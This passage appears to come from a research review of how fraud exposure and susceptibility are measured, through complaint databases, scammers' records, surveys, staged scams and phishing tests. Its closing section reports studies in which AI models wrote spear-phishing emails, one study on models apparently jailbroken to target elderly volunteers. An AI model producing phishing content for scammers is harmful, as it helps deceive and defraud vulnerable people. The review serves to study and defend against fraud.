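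Complaint rates vary too much between types of fraud for a single multiplier, such as about 21, to give a reliable estimate of the number of victims. Around 20% of people cheated in debt-relief schemes complained to one of these bodies, compared with less than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product, so the multiplier should be about 5 for debt relief and over 100 for weight loss. A database that includes both will make debt-relief fraud look far more common, relative to weight-loss fraud, than it is.

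Anderson found no statistically significant relationship between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining. Older people reported more in the FTC's 2017 data, which is consistent with Anderson's finding if their extra reports were about scams that failed. Suppose older people were twice as likely as younger people to report a failed scam, but were otherwise the same. If 40% of younger people's reports involved a loss, only 25% of older people's would, even though the two groups were equally susceptible.

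Complaints also give a distorted picture of which communities suffer most from fraud. Earlier studies disagreed even about which communities complain more. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers* (2018) cites a study of mortgage complaints in which areas with more Hispanic residents, more older people and more college graduates complained more, and richer areas complained less. A study of Better Business Bureau complaints in Wisconsin found the opposite for all of these groups. Neither study could distinguish communities with few victims from communities whose victims don't complain.

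Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, separated these possibilities with data from nine legal cases. In each case, the company's customer database identified the victims, so Raval could compare their postal areas with those of the people who complained. Complaints per 1,000 victims ranged from 0.35, in a case with over 12 million victims who typically lost less than $100, to 144, in a business-opportunity scheme where the average loss was about $2,800.

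After adjusting for other characteristics of each area, Raval estimated that complaints relative to victims fall by 61% as the share of Black residents goes from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the Hispanic share. The gap appeared in cases with large losses as well as small ones. Raval took this as evidence against the idea that victims in these areas don't know where to complain, since people who lose thousands of dollars have good reason to find out. Lower social trust seemed a better explanation, although nobody asked the victims about their reasons.

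In 2015, heavily Black areas nationwide had only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few Black residents. After Raval gave more weight to complaints from places where victims complain less, the estimated victimization rate in heavily Black areas was more than three times the rate in areas with few Black residents. The weights are based on nine cases and on the makeup of neighborhoods, not on data about individuals. Even if the weights are right, they produce an estimate of how many people were victims, which still combines exposure and susceptibility.

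Complaint data depend on people coming forward, so the age pattern in them has several possible explanations. According to *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024), people in their 70s and 80s report much larger losses than younger adults but are less likely to report being victims at all. A high total loss for older people in data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for example, could reflect more contacts, more success per contact, more money to lose or more willingness to report. DeLiema and colleagues proposed another explanation, that older victims pay more times, which they could test because they had records that did not depend on complaints.

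### Fraudsters' own records

These were the customer databases of the psychic and prize mail scams described earlier. They avoid a serious weakness of complaint data because fraudsters have good reason to record every payment, including those from victims who are too ashamed to complain or don't know they were defrauded. They also capture small losses that few people would file a complaint over. The average payment was $34 in the psychic scams and $24 in the others.

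To build a history for each person from the databases, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, had to match records that contained many misspelled names and addresses and sometimes reversed first and last names. They trained a matching program on pairs of records they had labeled as the same person or different people. Checks by hand suggested that 0.4% of the resulting identities combined several people and that the program missed at least 2.9% of true matches. Missed matches make one frequent payer look like several occasional ones, so the estimates of repeat payment are probably slightly too low. The team also left out 2.8 million payments to one prize scam because it could not link them to a name.

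Only the psychic scams asked for a date of birth, supposedly to make the reading more accurate. The researchers therefore knew the ages of 960,295 of the 1.38 million victims, including prize-scam victims only if they had also paid a psychic, so the results by age mostly describe people who answer letters from psychics.

In *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), DeLiema, Langton, Brannock and Preble examined how age was related to whether fraud victims paid again. They used a version of Cox regression for repeated events to estimate the rate at which the next payment followed, accounting for how many times each person had already paid. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again, and those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely.

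A 9% difference in the rate of paying again adds up because it applies after every payment. Suppose 85% of victims in their 50s paid again each time, for an average of 6.7 payments. A rate 9% higher over the same period would raise the 85% to about 87% and the average to 7.9. In the actual data, people in their 80s made up 15% of victims but accounted for 27% of payments and 30% of the money lost. DeLiema and colleagues had expected older victims to pay in quicker succession, but their payments were no closer together than those of people in their 50s.

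The odds of falling for both kinds of scam also varied with age. They were higher for people in their 60s and 70s than for those in their 50s, but lower for those over 80. The oldest victims were more likely to keep paying but less likely to answer both psychics and prize letters. If older people were simply more susceptible to everything, we would expect both figures to rise together. The oldest victims could differ because they received different letters or found different ones appealing.

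The National Institute of Justice concludes from this research that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be victims of mail fraud. That is probably true of victimization in these four scams, since 57% of the victims whose age was known were at least 60 when they first paid. DeLiema and colleagues also say that the findings help to settle who is most *susceptible*, but the data cannot show that without a count of the letters each person received. The 9% difference would appear if the scammers had simply sent people in their 70s and 80s 9% more letters.

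The researchers excluded about 470,000 people with only zero-dollar entries, the closest the records come to showing who resisted. Some of them may have replied without enclosing money. A dated list of every letter the scammers sent and who received it would add the people who never answered and allow a per-contact rate for each age group.

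## Surveys that ask who was targeted and who lost money

Surveys can find the many victims who never complain to anyone and so are missing from complaint databases. Most fraud surveys have a single stage, in which researchers ask respondents whether they have been victims but record nothing about scams that failed. The result is a victimization rate. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining financial fraud against older adults*, for instance, describes a US government survey that measured fraud this way among about 51,200 adults in 2017.

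### The dispute over age

Lee and Soberon-Ferrer reported in 1997 that consumers were more vulnerable to fraud if they were older, poorer, single or less educated. But in three later FTC telephone surveys, older people reported less fraud, except for bogus prize promotions. In one of these surveys, mentioned earlier, people over 65 reported fraud about half as often as those aged 45 to 54. DeLiema and colleagues summarize the dispute in their 2018 paper on elder fraud and also cite an online survey in which victims were 41 on average and non-victims 50.

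In their 2014 review, Ross, Grossmann and Schryer agreed with the later surveys and attributed the popular view partly to a stereotype of older people as lonely and too trusting. But none of these surveys counted the scams that each age group encountered and ignored, so Lee and Soberon-Ferrer's conclusion about vulnerability and the FTC's about victimization could both be right.

DeLiema and colleagues' own data came from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. Among 11,461 respondents, those who were younger, male, better educated or depressed were more likely to report fraud in the past five years. Educated men may be easier to fool, or may get more offers, as the telephone interviews in Arizona and Florida suggested.

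The wording of a question can affect how many people report fraud as much as the respondents' age does. About 5% of people in that study said yes to a general question about whether they had been victims of financial fraud. In 2016, DeLiema and colleagues instead asked 1,260 respondents about specific kinds of investment fraud, and 8% reported at least one. Specific questions probably help people remember, but the 2016 survey also used a broader definition. It counted anyone who had invested after a free-meal sales seminar as a victim, whether or not the investment was fraudulent.

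One-stage surveys have the same weakness when researchers use them to follow a trend. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that the share of Health and Retirement Study respondents reporting fraud rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. More scams, more convincing scams or greater willingness to admit a loss could each have produced the rise. People who scored higher on a scale of financial vulnerability in 2018 were more likely to report fraud in 2022. Measuring vulnerability first makes it less likely that the fraud caused the high score, but high scorers may still have encountered more scams.

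### Asking about contact first

In a two-stage survey, researchers first ask whether any scam reached the respondent, and ask about losses only if one did. The first answer gives *reach*, the share of a population that attempts actually come into contact with. The victimization rate is then

reach × share of those reached who lost money.

The 2015 China Household Finance Survey asked 37,289 households in 29 provinces whether they had encountered fraud in the past year by telephone, text message, social app, phishing, an acquaintance or another route. It then asked those that had whether they lost money as a result. *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* analyzed the responses and found that 58.6% of households had encountered fraud and 6.05% of those had lost money. Multiplying the two rates gives the 3.5% reported earlier.

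*Understanding Aging and Consumer Fraud Victimization in the Chinese Context* (Fan and Yu, 2021) used nationally representative Chinese data to estimate how age affects the chance of being reached by fraudsters and the chance of losing money once reached, after adjusting for other social and economic differences. Fraudsters reached people aged 65 to 74 about as often as younger people, and those aged 75 and over less often. Once reached, both older groups were significantly more likely to lose money. This second effect was stronger, so older people in China had a higher overall risk of victimization. For example, a group that fraudsters reach 20% less often must lose money 25% more often per person reached to have the same victimization rate.

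Fan and Yu's result is the best survey evidence that older people are more susceptible, but it has two limits. First, the person who knew most about the household's finances answered for everyone. If a son answered for a household in which his mother had paid a fraudster, the loss would count under his age. Second, the second stage gives a loss rate per household reached, not per contact. If each household had 20 independent contacts, a loss rate of 6.05% would mean a susceptibility of 0.31% per contact. If each had 30 contacts at the same susceptibility, 8.9% of households would lose money. A higher loss rate among the older people whom fraudsters reached could therefore mean that fraudsters contacted them more often.

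The survey is little help in predicting who loses money. *Integrating Individual Factors* trained a machine-learning model on 150 household characteristics to identify households that had encountered fraud, and another to identify which of those had lost money. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.675 and the second only 0.577. Households with more assets and income were more likely to encounter fraud but no more likely to lose money once they had. Either susceptibility depends on traits that a survey of household finances doesn't cover, or much of it depends on the particular scam and when it arrives.

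### An American survey and a British one

In the United States, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013) found that older people were more likely to be targeted and more likely to lose money once targeted. Researchers told 2,364 people aged 40 and over about 11 kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, without calling them frauds. They asked whether respondents had *ever* received such an offer, taken it up, or lost a substantial amount on it.

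| Age | Received an offer | Took one up | Lost money | Lost money, among those who received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 78% | 31% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 65 and over | 93% | 49% | 16% | 17.2% |

The foundation concluded that people aged 65 and over were 34% more likely to lose money once solicited than people in their forties. This is doubtful because the survey asked whether people had "ever" lost money, and older people have had more years in which to lose it. If everyone faced a 0.4% chance of such a loss in each year of adult life, about 10% would have had one by age 45 and 19% by age 72, which is more than the 16% that older respondents reported. The comparison is rough because some of these scams, such as those sent by email, are too recent for older respondents to have faced them all their adult lives, but a longer life could still account for the entire gap.

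Other answers in the same survey suggest that older people were more cautious. People in their forties rated the appeal of a pitch for an investment paying at least 2% a day at 6.35 out of 10 on average, while those 65 and over rated it at 5.16. Ten percent of the younger group and 1% of the older group said they would invest in an offer that left no time to investigate, though stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior.

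Wealth complicates the results further. Among respondents who had received an offer, about 19% of those with postgraduate education had lost money, compared with 9% of those who had finished only high school. This gap probably doesn't mean that postgraduate study makes people gullible, since someone with no savings can't lose them on a penny stock, however appealing the offer. Older people also tend to have more to invest.

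Britain's phishing data cover a much shorter period, the month before the interview. Half of adults in England and Wales reported receiving a phishing message, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Who is most at risk from phishing attacks?* (2022). People aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to report one. Reports were also more common among people in work than among the unemployed (56% against 39%), and in the least deprived areas of England than in the most deprived (56% against 42%). Only one in four people aged 75 or over reported receiving one, according to *Fraud rises as criminals exploit the cost of living crisis*.

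People aged 35 to 44 were the most likely to reply or click, at 5%, compared with 2% for those aged 25 to 34, according to Hicomply (2022), a company that sells security-compliance software. Nearly equal shares of the two groups (60% and 58%) had received a message, so a difference in reach can't explain the gap, though the number of messages per person might. Replying or clicking is also an early step toward harm, so the age group that does it most may not lose the most. Tech Monitor reported that about 11% of those who responded gave up personal information, so of every 1,000 recipients, about 30 responded and three gave up information.

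### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Period | What counted as contact | What counted as success | Reach among older people | Success once reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Fan and Yu | Past year | Any fraud the household encountered | Loss of money | Same at 65–74, lower at 75 and over | Higher |
| US, FINRA Investor Education Foundation | Lifetime | Any of 11 risky investment or money offers | Substantial loss | Higher | Higher |
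| England and Wales, ONS | Past month | A suspected phishing message | A reply or click | Lower at 75 and over | Highest at 35–44 |

These surveys differ in the type of fraud they cover as well as in country, and the type of fraud may matter more. The American offers were mostly investments, which salespeople aim at people with savings. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 53% often or occasionally got investment offers in the mail. Phishing messages go to people with email accounts and mobile phones. A fraudster who pretends to be a delivery company, as in 54% of British recipients' cases, has most to gain from people who are expecting a parcel. An age group can be susceptible to one of these approaches and resistant to another, so there may be no single answer to whether older people are easier to fool.

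Researchers also use the same words for different things. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation defined "fraud susceptibility" to include merely being contacted by a fraudster. In *Financial Fraud against Older People in Hong Kong*, 595 of 1,061 older people had experienced "lifetime victimization", but only 133 of the 595 lost money in the most recent event. Most of that "victimization" would count as contact in other surveys. Kieffer and Mottola (2018) list inconsistent definitions, different study populations and different types of fraud among the main reasons why estimates of fraud vary so widely.

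Many frauds don't require persuading the victim. The Office for National Statistics estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud against people in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, and in 79% of them the victim and the offender had no contact. For bank and credit account fraud the figure was 90%. Using stolen card details doesn't test the cardholder's judgment, so these incidents provide no evidence about susceptibility to deception. Consumer fraud is harder to classify, because a buyer can fall for a false advertisement without communicating with the seller. But because stolen account details account for more than half of all incidents, a rise in total fraud, such as that year's 31% increase, doesn't by itself show that more people were persuaded.

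### Routine activities and a sample of victims

Criminologists often explain who becomes a victim with *routine activity theory*, which Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979. A crime becomes possible when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian, such as a watchful relative or a security system, is there to stop it. People's daily habits determine how often this happens. Applied to fraud, the theory treats exposure as depending partly on the target's behavior. But "suitable target" mixes exposure with susceptibility, because it covers both how easily an offender can reach people and how easily they give in.

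*Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to the 905 known victims described earlier. US postal inspectors had identified their households by tracing replies to fraudulent mail sent in 2022 and 2023. The respondents, whose average age was 75, reported whether they had lost money in the past year to each of five kinds of fraud: prizes, products, investments, charities, and romance or family impostors.

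People who were older, lonelier, more willing to take financial risks or unable to cover a $2,000 emergency reported more kinds of fraud, as did people with the habits mentioned earlier, such as opening junk mail. More frequent internet users reported fewer kinds, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Living with others, socializing and asking for financial advice made no difference, so the survey gave little support to the part of the theory about guardians.

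Loneliness could increase exposure or susceptibility. The researchers suggest that scammers appeal to unmet needs for company, which would make lonely people more susceptible, but lonely people may also answer the phone more often. The result for online activity is probably due in part to which frauds the survey covered. It did not directly measure phishing or online shopping scams, which frequent internet users are likely to encounter. People who spend little time online may also rely more on the mail and the telephone, through which many of the five kinds of fraud arrive.

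The sample contained only victims, so DeLiema and colleagues could compare people who fell for several kinds of fraud in the past year with people who fell for one or none, but could not compare victims with people who never fall for fraud. Suppose 80% of victims answered calls from unknown numbers. The habit would be a warning sign if 40% of the general public did the same, but not if 80% did. How people entered the sample can also distort comparisons within it. Everyone belonged to a household that had answered a mail scam, so the sample left out frequent internet users who ignore their mail and perhaps lose money online instead.

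### Forgotten scams and undiscovered ones

Few people remember every suspicious message they delete, but most remember losing money. Two-stage surveys therefore miss many failed contacts and make scams look more successful than they are. Complaint data have a similar bias, but it comes from what people choose to report rather than what they remember. Forgetting can also create a false difference between age groups. In the following invented example, a scam reaches 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and 1% of each group lose money. Everyone who lost money remembers it, but older people remember fewer of the failed attempts.

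| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost money, and remember it | 10 | 10 |
| Lost nothing, but remember the scam | 396 (40% of 990) | 198 (20% of 990) |
| Report having been reached | 406 | 208 |
| Apparent loss rate once reached | 2.5% | 4.8% |

If older people forget more of the scams that failed, a researcher could wrongly conclude that scammers reach them half as often as younger people and fool them twice as easily. Fan and Yu found this pattern of lower reported exposure and higher apparent susceptibility among people aged 75 and over. Forgetting is a less natural explanation for people aged 65 to 74, who reported being reached about as often as younger people. If they too had forgotten more failed scams, fraudsters must have reached more of them in the first place.

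Some victims never discover the fraud, which lowers the measured loss rate. If half of the older victims in the example did not know they had been cheated and mentioned no scam, the older group's apparent loss rate would fall to 2.5% and the two errors would cancel exactly, though in practice they may not. In the FINRA Investor Education Foundation's survey, 11% of respondents had lost money on a likely fraud, but only 4% said yes when asked directly whether they had ever put money into a fraudulent investment. The foundation interpreted this gap as under-reporting of more than 60%. That figure is probably too high, since the 11% includes people whose investment was legitimate but did badly.

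Surveys can also miss exposure when a deception succeeds, because someone who mistakes a phishing text for a genuine delivery notice will not report it as phishing. Conversely, people who know more about fraud may notice more of it. *Association of Financial Literacy and Risk Preference With Fraud Exposure and Victimization*, which used the Chinese household survey, linked greater financial literacy to more reported exposure and more victimization. Financially literate people may attract more fraudsters, or they may recognize attempts that others miss. In *Who's at Risk and Why?*, Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025) found that older Chinese people with earlier experience of fraud had more exposure, more victimization and larger losses. Fraudsters do return to past victims, but past victims may also be quicker to recognize the next attempt and mention it to an interviewer.

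Some respondents also report fraud that happened outside the period the survey asks about. In the Health and Retirement Study, 55 people who said they had been defrauded in the past five years gave an earlier year for the fraud. DeLiema and colleagues could exclude them only because the questionnaire asked for the year. Nobody could fill in that questionnaire for a respondent with severe cognitive impairment, and the British crime survey leaves out people who don't live in private households, such as care home residents. Both surveys may therefore miss some of the most susceptible older people.

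### Correcting for who was reached

A two-stage survey can mislead even if everyone remembers perfectly. The people fraudsters reach differ from those they don't, and the difference may vary with age. In another invented example, half of younger people and half of older people answer calls from unknown numbers. At any age, people who answer these calls lose money 10% of the time once a scam reaches them, compared with 2% for people who don't answer them. Fraudsters reach most younger people online, whether or not they answer such calls, but reach older people mainly by telephone.

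| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown calls: reached, of 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Do not answer: reached, of 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Lost money | 40 + 8 = 48 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| Loss rate once reached | 6.0% | 8.0% |

If fraudsters reached everyone, both groups would have a loss rate of 6%. Older people appear more susceptible only because those who ignore unknown calls have mostly dropped out of the analysis. A researcher who had asked about telephone habits could compare older and younger people with the same habits, but could not do this for traits that nobody measured, such as trust or impulsiveness.

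Economists handle this with a selection model, named after James Heckman, which estimates contact and loss together. In simplified form, it has two equations:

- Fraud reaches a household if *ax* + *cz* + *u* > 0.
- A household that fraud has reached loses money if *bx* + *v* > 0.

Here *x* stands for measured characteristics such as age and income, *u* and *v* stand for everything unmeasured, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights to be estimated. The second equation can be estimated from the exposed households alone if *u* and *v* are unrelated. If they are correlated, the exposed households have unusual values of *v*, and an estimate of *b* from them alone will usually be wrong.

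The variable *z* makes the correction possible. It must affect whether fraud reaches a household but have no direct effect on whether the household loses money. Suppose that fraud reaches nearly every household in areas where *z* is high and few where it is low. If the households it reaches in low-*z* areas lose money more often than otherwise similar households it reaches in high-*z* areas, this is evidence that fraud tends to reach susceptible households first, and the model adjusts *b* accordingly.

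Gao, Ma and Xu (2021), in *Credit Constraints and Fraud Victimization*, applied such a model to the urban part of the Chinese household survey to test whether households that cannot borrow enough are more likely to fall for fraud. Among households that fraudsters had approached, those short of credit were 2.3 percentage points more likely to lose money, a large difference compared with the survey's overall rate of 6%. They used average spending on online shopping in the household's community as *z*, reasoning that shopping sites leak personal data to fraudsters. Their main findings held up after the correction, which suggests that selective targeting did not produce them.

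This is less reassuring if online shopping in a community affects more than the chance of contact. It could change which scams arrive, since fake refunds make sense only to people who shop online. It could also give neighbors more experience of fraud to share. The survey data alone can't rule out either effect. The standard model also assumes that *u* and *v* jointly follow a normal distribution, and without a valid *z* the correction would depend almost entirely on that assumption. The model treats each household's report of whether fraud reached it as accurate, so it doesn't correct for forgetting.

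## Simulated scams and phishing tests

Surveys depend on people remembering the scams that failed. Researchers can avoid this problem by staging a harmless imitation of a scam and recording who responds. They send everyone the same message the same number of times, a form of forced exposure, so the response rate estimates susceptibility to that message. However, they control only the number of attempts, since some people never open the email or pick up the phone.

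### A staged government call

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues staged a scam for 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of 86, who already belonged to a long-term study of aging. They received letters, emails and phone calls from an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, about unusual activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent tried twice to call each person. 186 people answered, and another 17 called the number in the letters and emails.

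The researchers classed 106 people as "converted", which is 16.4% of the whole group but 52% of the 203 who spoke to the agent. The lower figure estimates how often the same campaign would succeed against a similar group, including those who don't pick up the phone. The higher figure is a per-contact rate, but it applies only to people who answer or return such calls.

Some of the people who never spoke to the agent might have been easy to fool if the agent had reached them. About 14% of them had dementia, the same share as among those who converted, compared with 4% of those who answered but were skeptical. People who called the agency themselves converted more often than those who answered a call (71% against 51%). This may be because more trusting people choose to make contact, but only 17 people called, so the difference could be due to chance.

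"Conversion" was also a broad measure of success, since it included anyone who talked to the agent without raising doubts, even if they revealed nothing useful. About 12% of all participants shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Yu and colleagues think their estimates are probably low, because real fraudsters pose as agencies that people have heard of.

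Asking these people about past fraud would not have identified those who fell for the call. Only 6.7% of the converted had reported being fraud victims, compared with 12.6% of the skeptics, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### One click per message, or one click per year

Employers run many of the largest tests, because they can send simulated phishing emails to their whole staff. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company that sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees over 15 months. Some emails directed employees to enter a password on a fake website, and others had an attachment that prompted them to enable macros, which are small programs that can install malicious software.

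| | Share of emails sent | Share of employees, at least once in 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 5.7% | 32.1% |
| Submitted a password or enabled macros | 4.1% | 25.4% |

A researcher could accurately report that about one in 18 emails worked, or that a third of the staff clicked, but the second figure means little without the number of emails sent.

If every employee had been equally likely to click on every email, about 37% would have clicked at least once and about 1,050 people at least twice, according to the formula for repeated contacts. Fewer people than predicted clicked at least once, but 1,448 clicked at least twice. Susceptibility therefore varied between employees, though the experiment caused some of the variation by showing two-thirds of the participants a warning above each simulated email. Those participants clicked on between 3% and 4% of the emails, compared with about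 10% for those who saw no warning. Allowing for the warnings lowers the prediction only from 37% to about 35%, so most of the gap must have another cause, such as differences between people.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a link, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once.

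Fixing the number of emails also makes these studies good tests of protective measures, because scammers can't distort the result by moving on to other people. At Lain's company, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. The trained half clicked 3,593 times in total, and the untrained half clicked 3,087 times. In the hospital study, training lowered the click rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points.

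### Difficulty and delivery

The choice of message mattered far more than the training. At the hospital, 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Only 7.6% clicked on a notice about enrolling for employee benefits, although that subject is similar to vacation policy. A manager who sent the password email before a training course and the vacation email after it would mistakenly conclude that the course had made employees more likely to click.

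Click rates also depend on whether the message arrived and whether anyone opened it. Because of a configuration error, the hospital's email system quarantined nearly all the simulated emails to two groups of employees, each in a different month. Ho and colleagues excluded each group for the month concerned. Including them would have made the employees look almost impossible to fool. In other months, Microsoft's security software followed some of the links automatically. The researchers also removed those clicks, which could have made employees look more gullible than they were.

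In the Chicago study, 80 of the 223 people with email addresses on file did not open the fake agency's email. Eight people clicked the link, which is 3.6% of those who received the email and 5.6% of those who opened it. Lain and colleagues could not calculate the second rate because the company did not record who opened its emails.

The hospital let its simulated phishing emails past its filters, as is standard practice, so the click rate is per *delivered* email. If a criminal sent the same email, the filters would block some copies, and the success rate per email sent would be lower even if employees behaved the same way.

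### Rating how hard a message is to spot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale so that employers could account for how hard a phishing email is to spot when they interpret click rates. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) proposed rating each email on two features. The first is the number of cues that might give it away, such as spelling mistakes, a suspicious address or a threat. Up to 8 cues count as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. The second is "premise alignment", or how well the email's story fits the recipients' work and circumstances. An email with few cues and a fitting story gets the highest difficulty rating.

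NIST applied the scale to seven exercises with its own staff:

| Email | Cues | Premise alignment | Rated difficulty | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director | 7 | High | Very difficult | 49% |
| Warning about visits to banned websites | 14 | High | Very difficult | 44% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | Very difficult | 21% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 12% |
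| Valentine's card | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9% |
| Security token check | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9% |

The three emails with the highest difficulty rating got the most clicks, but the researchers had used the same click rates to set the cutoffs for few, some and many cues, so this result does not independently test the rating. Five of the exercises involved only about 70 people each, and the paper's head counts for the top two are inconsistent, so those two rates are approximate.

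Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, report a better test at a financial technology firm. The firm's security staff rated 19 simulated phishing emails with the scale, then sent one, chosen at random, to each of 12,511 employees. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. The rating accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in whether individual employees clicked, so it can help predict a large group's click rate but not what any one person will do.

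The correction compares only emails of similar difficulty. If the firm sent 80% easy emails and 20% hard ones in one year, and the reverse in the next, its overall click rate would rise from 8.6% to 13.4%, even though nobody had become easier to fool. The separate click rates for easy and hard emails would stay at 7% and 15%.

This is only a rough correction, since even among emails that NIST rated "very difficult", click rates ranged from 21% to 49%. The scale also cannot convert a click rate for an easy email into an estimate for a hard one. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) asks each organization to adapt the method to its own staff, which may make ratings from different organizations hard to compare.

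Difficulty also depends on the recipient. An email about an unpaid invoice is plausible to someone who pays invoices at work but odd to a laboratory scientist. Sending everyone the same message therefore makes exposure equal but may not make the test equally hard.

### Younger and older recipients

A comparison of age groups may depend on which message researchers choose if some messages work better on one group than another. University of Florida psychologists reported in The Conversation that older adults in their phishing research were more likely to fall for emails that appealed to reciprocation, the tendency to repay a favor. Younger adults were more likely to fall for emails about scarcity, such as a discount that would end within a day. The article doesn't give the size of these effects.

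*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* summarizes earlier field experiments in which researchers sent simulated phishing emails to people who didn't know they were being tested. It reports that these experiments consistently found older people more vulnerable. Because the researchers fixed exposure, the experiments are better evidence on susceptibility than the surveys.

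The age pattern at Lain's company was less simple. Employees aged 18 and 19 were much more likely to click than any other age group, while those in their fifties were more at risk than those in their twenties or over 60. People who still work after 60 may not be typical of their age. The Chicago study can't be used to compare younger and older adults because its youngest participant was nearly 65. Risk at Lain's company also varied by type of job. The most vulnerable employees were older than average and used computers every day, but mostly for one specialized program, as shop staff did.

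*A review of organization-oriented phishing research* reports that younger users are more susceptible at early stages, when they receive and open emails, and older users at later ones, such as visiting a phishing site. Receiving an email is a matter of exposure, but opening it and visiting the site both affect the click rate. If younger people opened half of their emails and clicked in 10% of those, while older people opened a quarter and clicked in 20%, both groups would click in 5% of the emails they received. The equal click rates would not show that older people were twice as likely to click after opening an email.

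### How far a click is from a loss

In NIST's security token exercise, the link led to a page that asked for a username and password. Only 24% of those who clicked, or 2.1% of all recipients, entered anything. Steves and colleagues suggest that the request made people suspicious, since NIST's annual training strongly emphasizes not sharing passwords.

At the company in Lain's study, by contrast, the number of dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, was 73% of the number of clicks. This figure overestimates the share of clickers who went further. For the three emails with attachments, the company could not detect that someone had opened the file unless they also enabled macros, so it counted only the people who did both. It also did not check whether the passwords were real, and some employees may have typed nonsense.

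A stolen password doesn't always lead to a loss either. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in a later test on older volunteers said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. In some attacks, however, the click alone is enough to cause harm, because the page installs malicious software. Ho and colleagues counted every click as a failure partly for this reason. So researchers can't convert clicks into losses by multiplying by a single factor. They would need to know what the attacker wanted and what the bank or employer would have blocked.

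### Phishing emails written by AI

The steps between a click and a loss also matter when AI writes the email, because the main experiments measured only clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field, and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Nobody told them that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks.

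The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for personalized emails written by an AI model, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. In similar studies a year earlier, AI emails had matched the experts' only with human help.

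AI and human experts did equally well, but each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points in either direction. AI could be considerably better or worse than experts. The gap between the ordinary email and the other three is too large to be chance.

The relevant comparison depends on what scammers would send without AI. AI made no measurable difference to success per contact if they would otherwise have hired experts, but it multiplied clicks by four and a half if they would have sent ordinary mass emails. The comparison with mass emails is probably more relevant for most people, because personalized emails have been too expensive to send to everyone. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. As in Herley's cost model, that would give scammers reason to pursue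 more people, so AI could also increase exposure.

Only 60 of the 101 participants were "active", meaning that they claimed the gift or clicked on the phishing link. The researchers note that some people may not have checked their email, so the true click rates could be higher. But dividing clicks by the number of active participants would overcorrect, because everyone who clicked counts as active, while someone who read the email and ignored it counts only if they also claimed the gift.

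For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on older people. They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails. Each volunteer received one to three phishing emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked once each, which amounts to 4.5% of the 268 emails sent.

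The headline figure, that AI phishing "compromised" 11% of participants, counts clicks, and nobody lost anything. No group received human-written emails, so the study shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than human-written phishing. The emails came from five companies' models, and eight of the 12 clicks were on emails written by Meta's. The study used several email templates, so this may reflect differences between templates as much as between models.

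The gap between the 4.5% for older volunteers and the 54% for university recruits doesn't show that older people are harder to fool, because the two groups received different kinds of emails. The university emails matched each recipient's field of work, whereas one of the emails to older people offered a free coffee at a charity event. Both studies used models from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may write more convincing emails.

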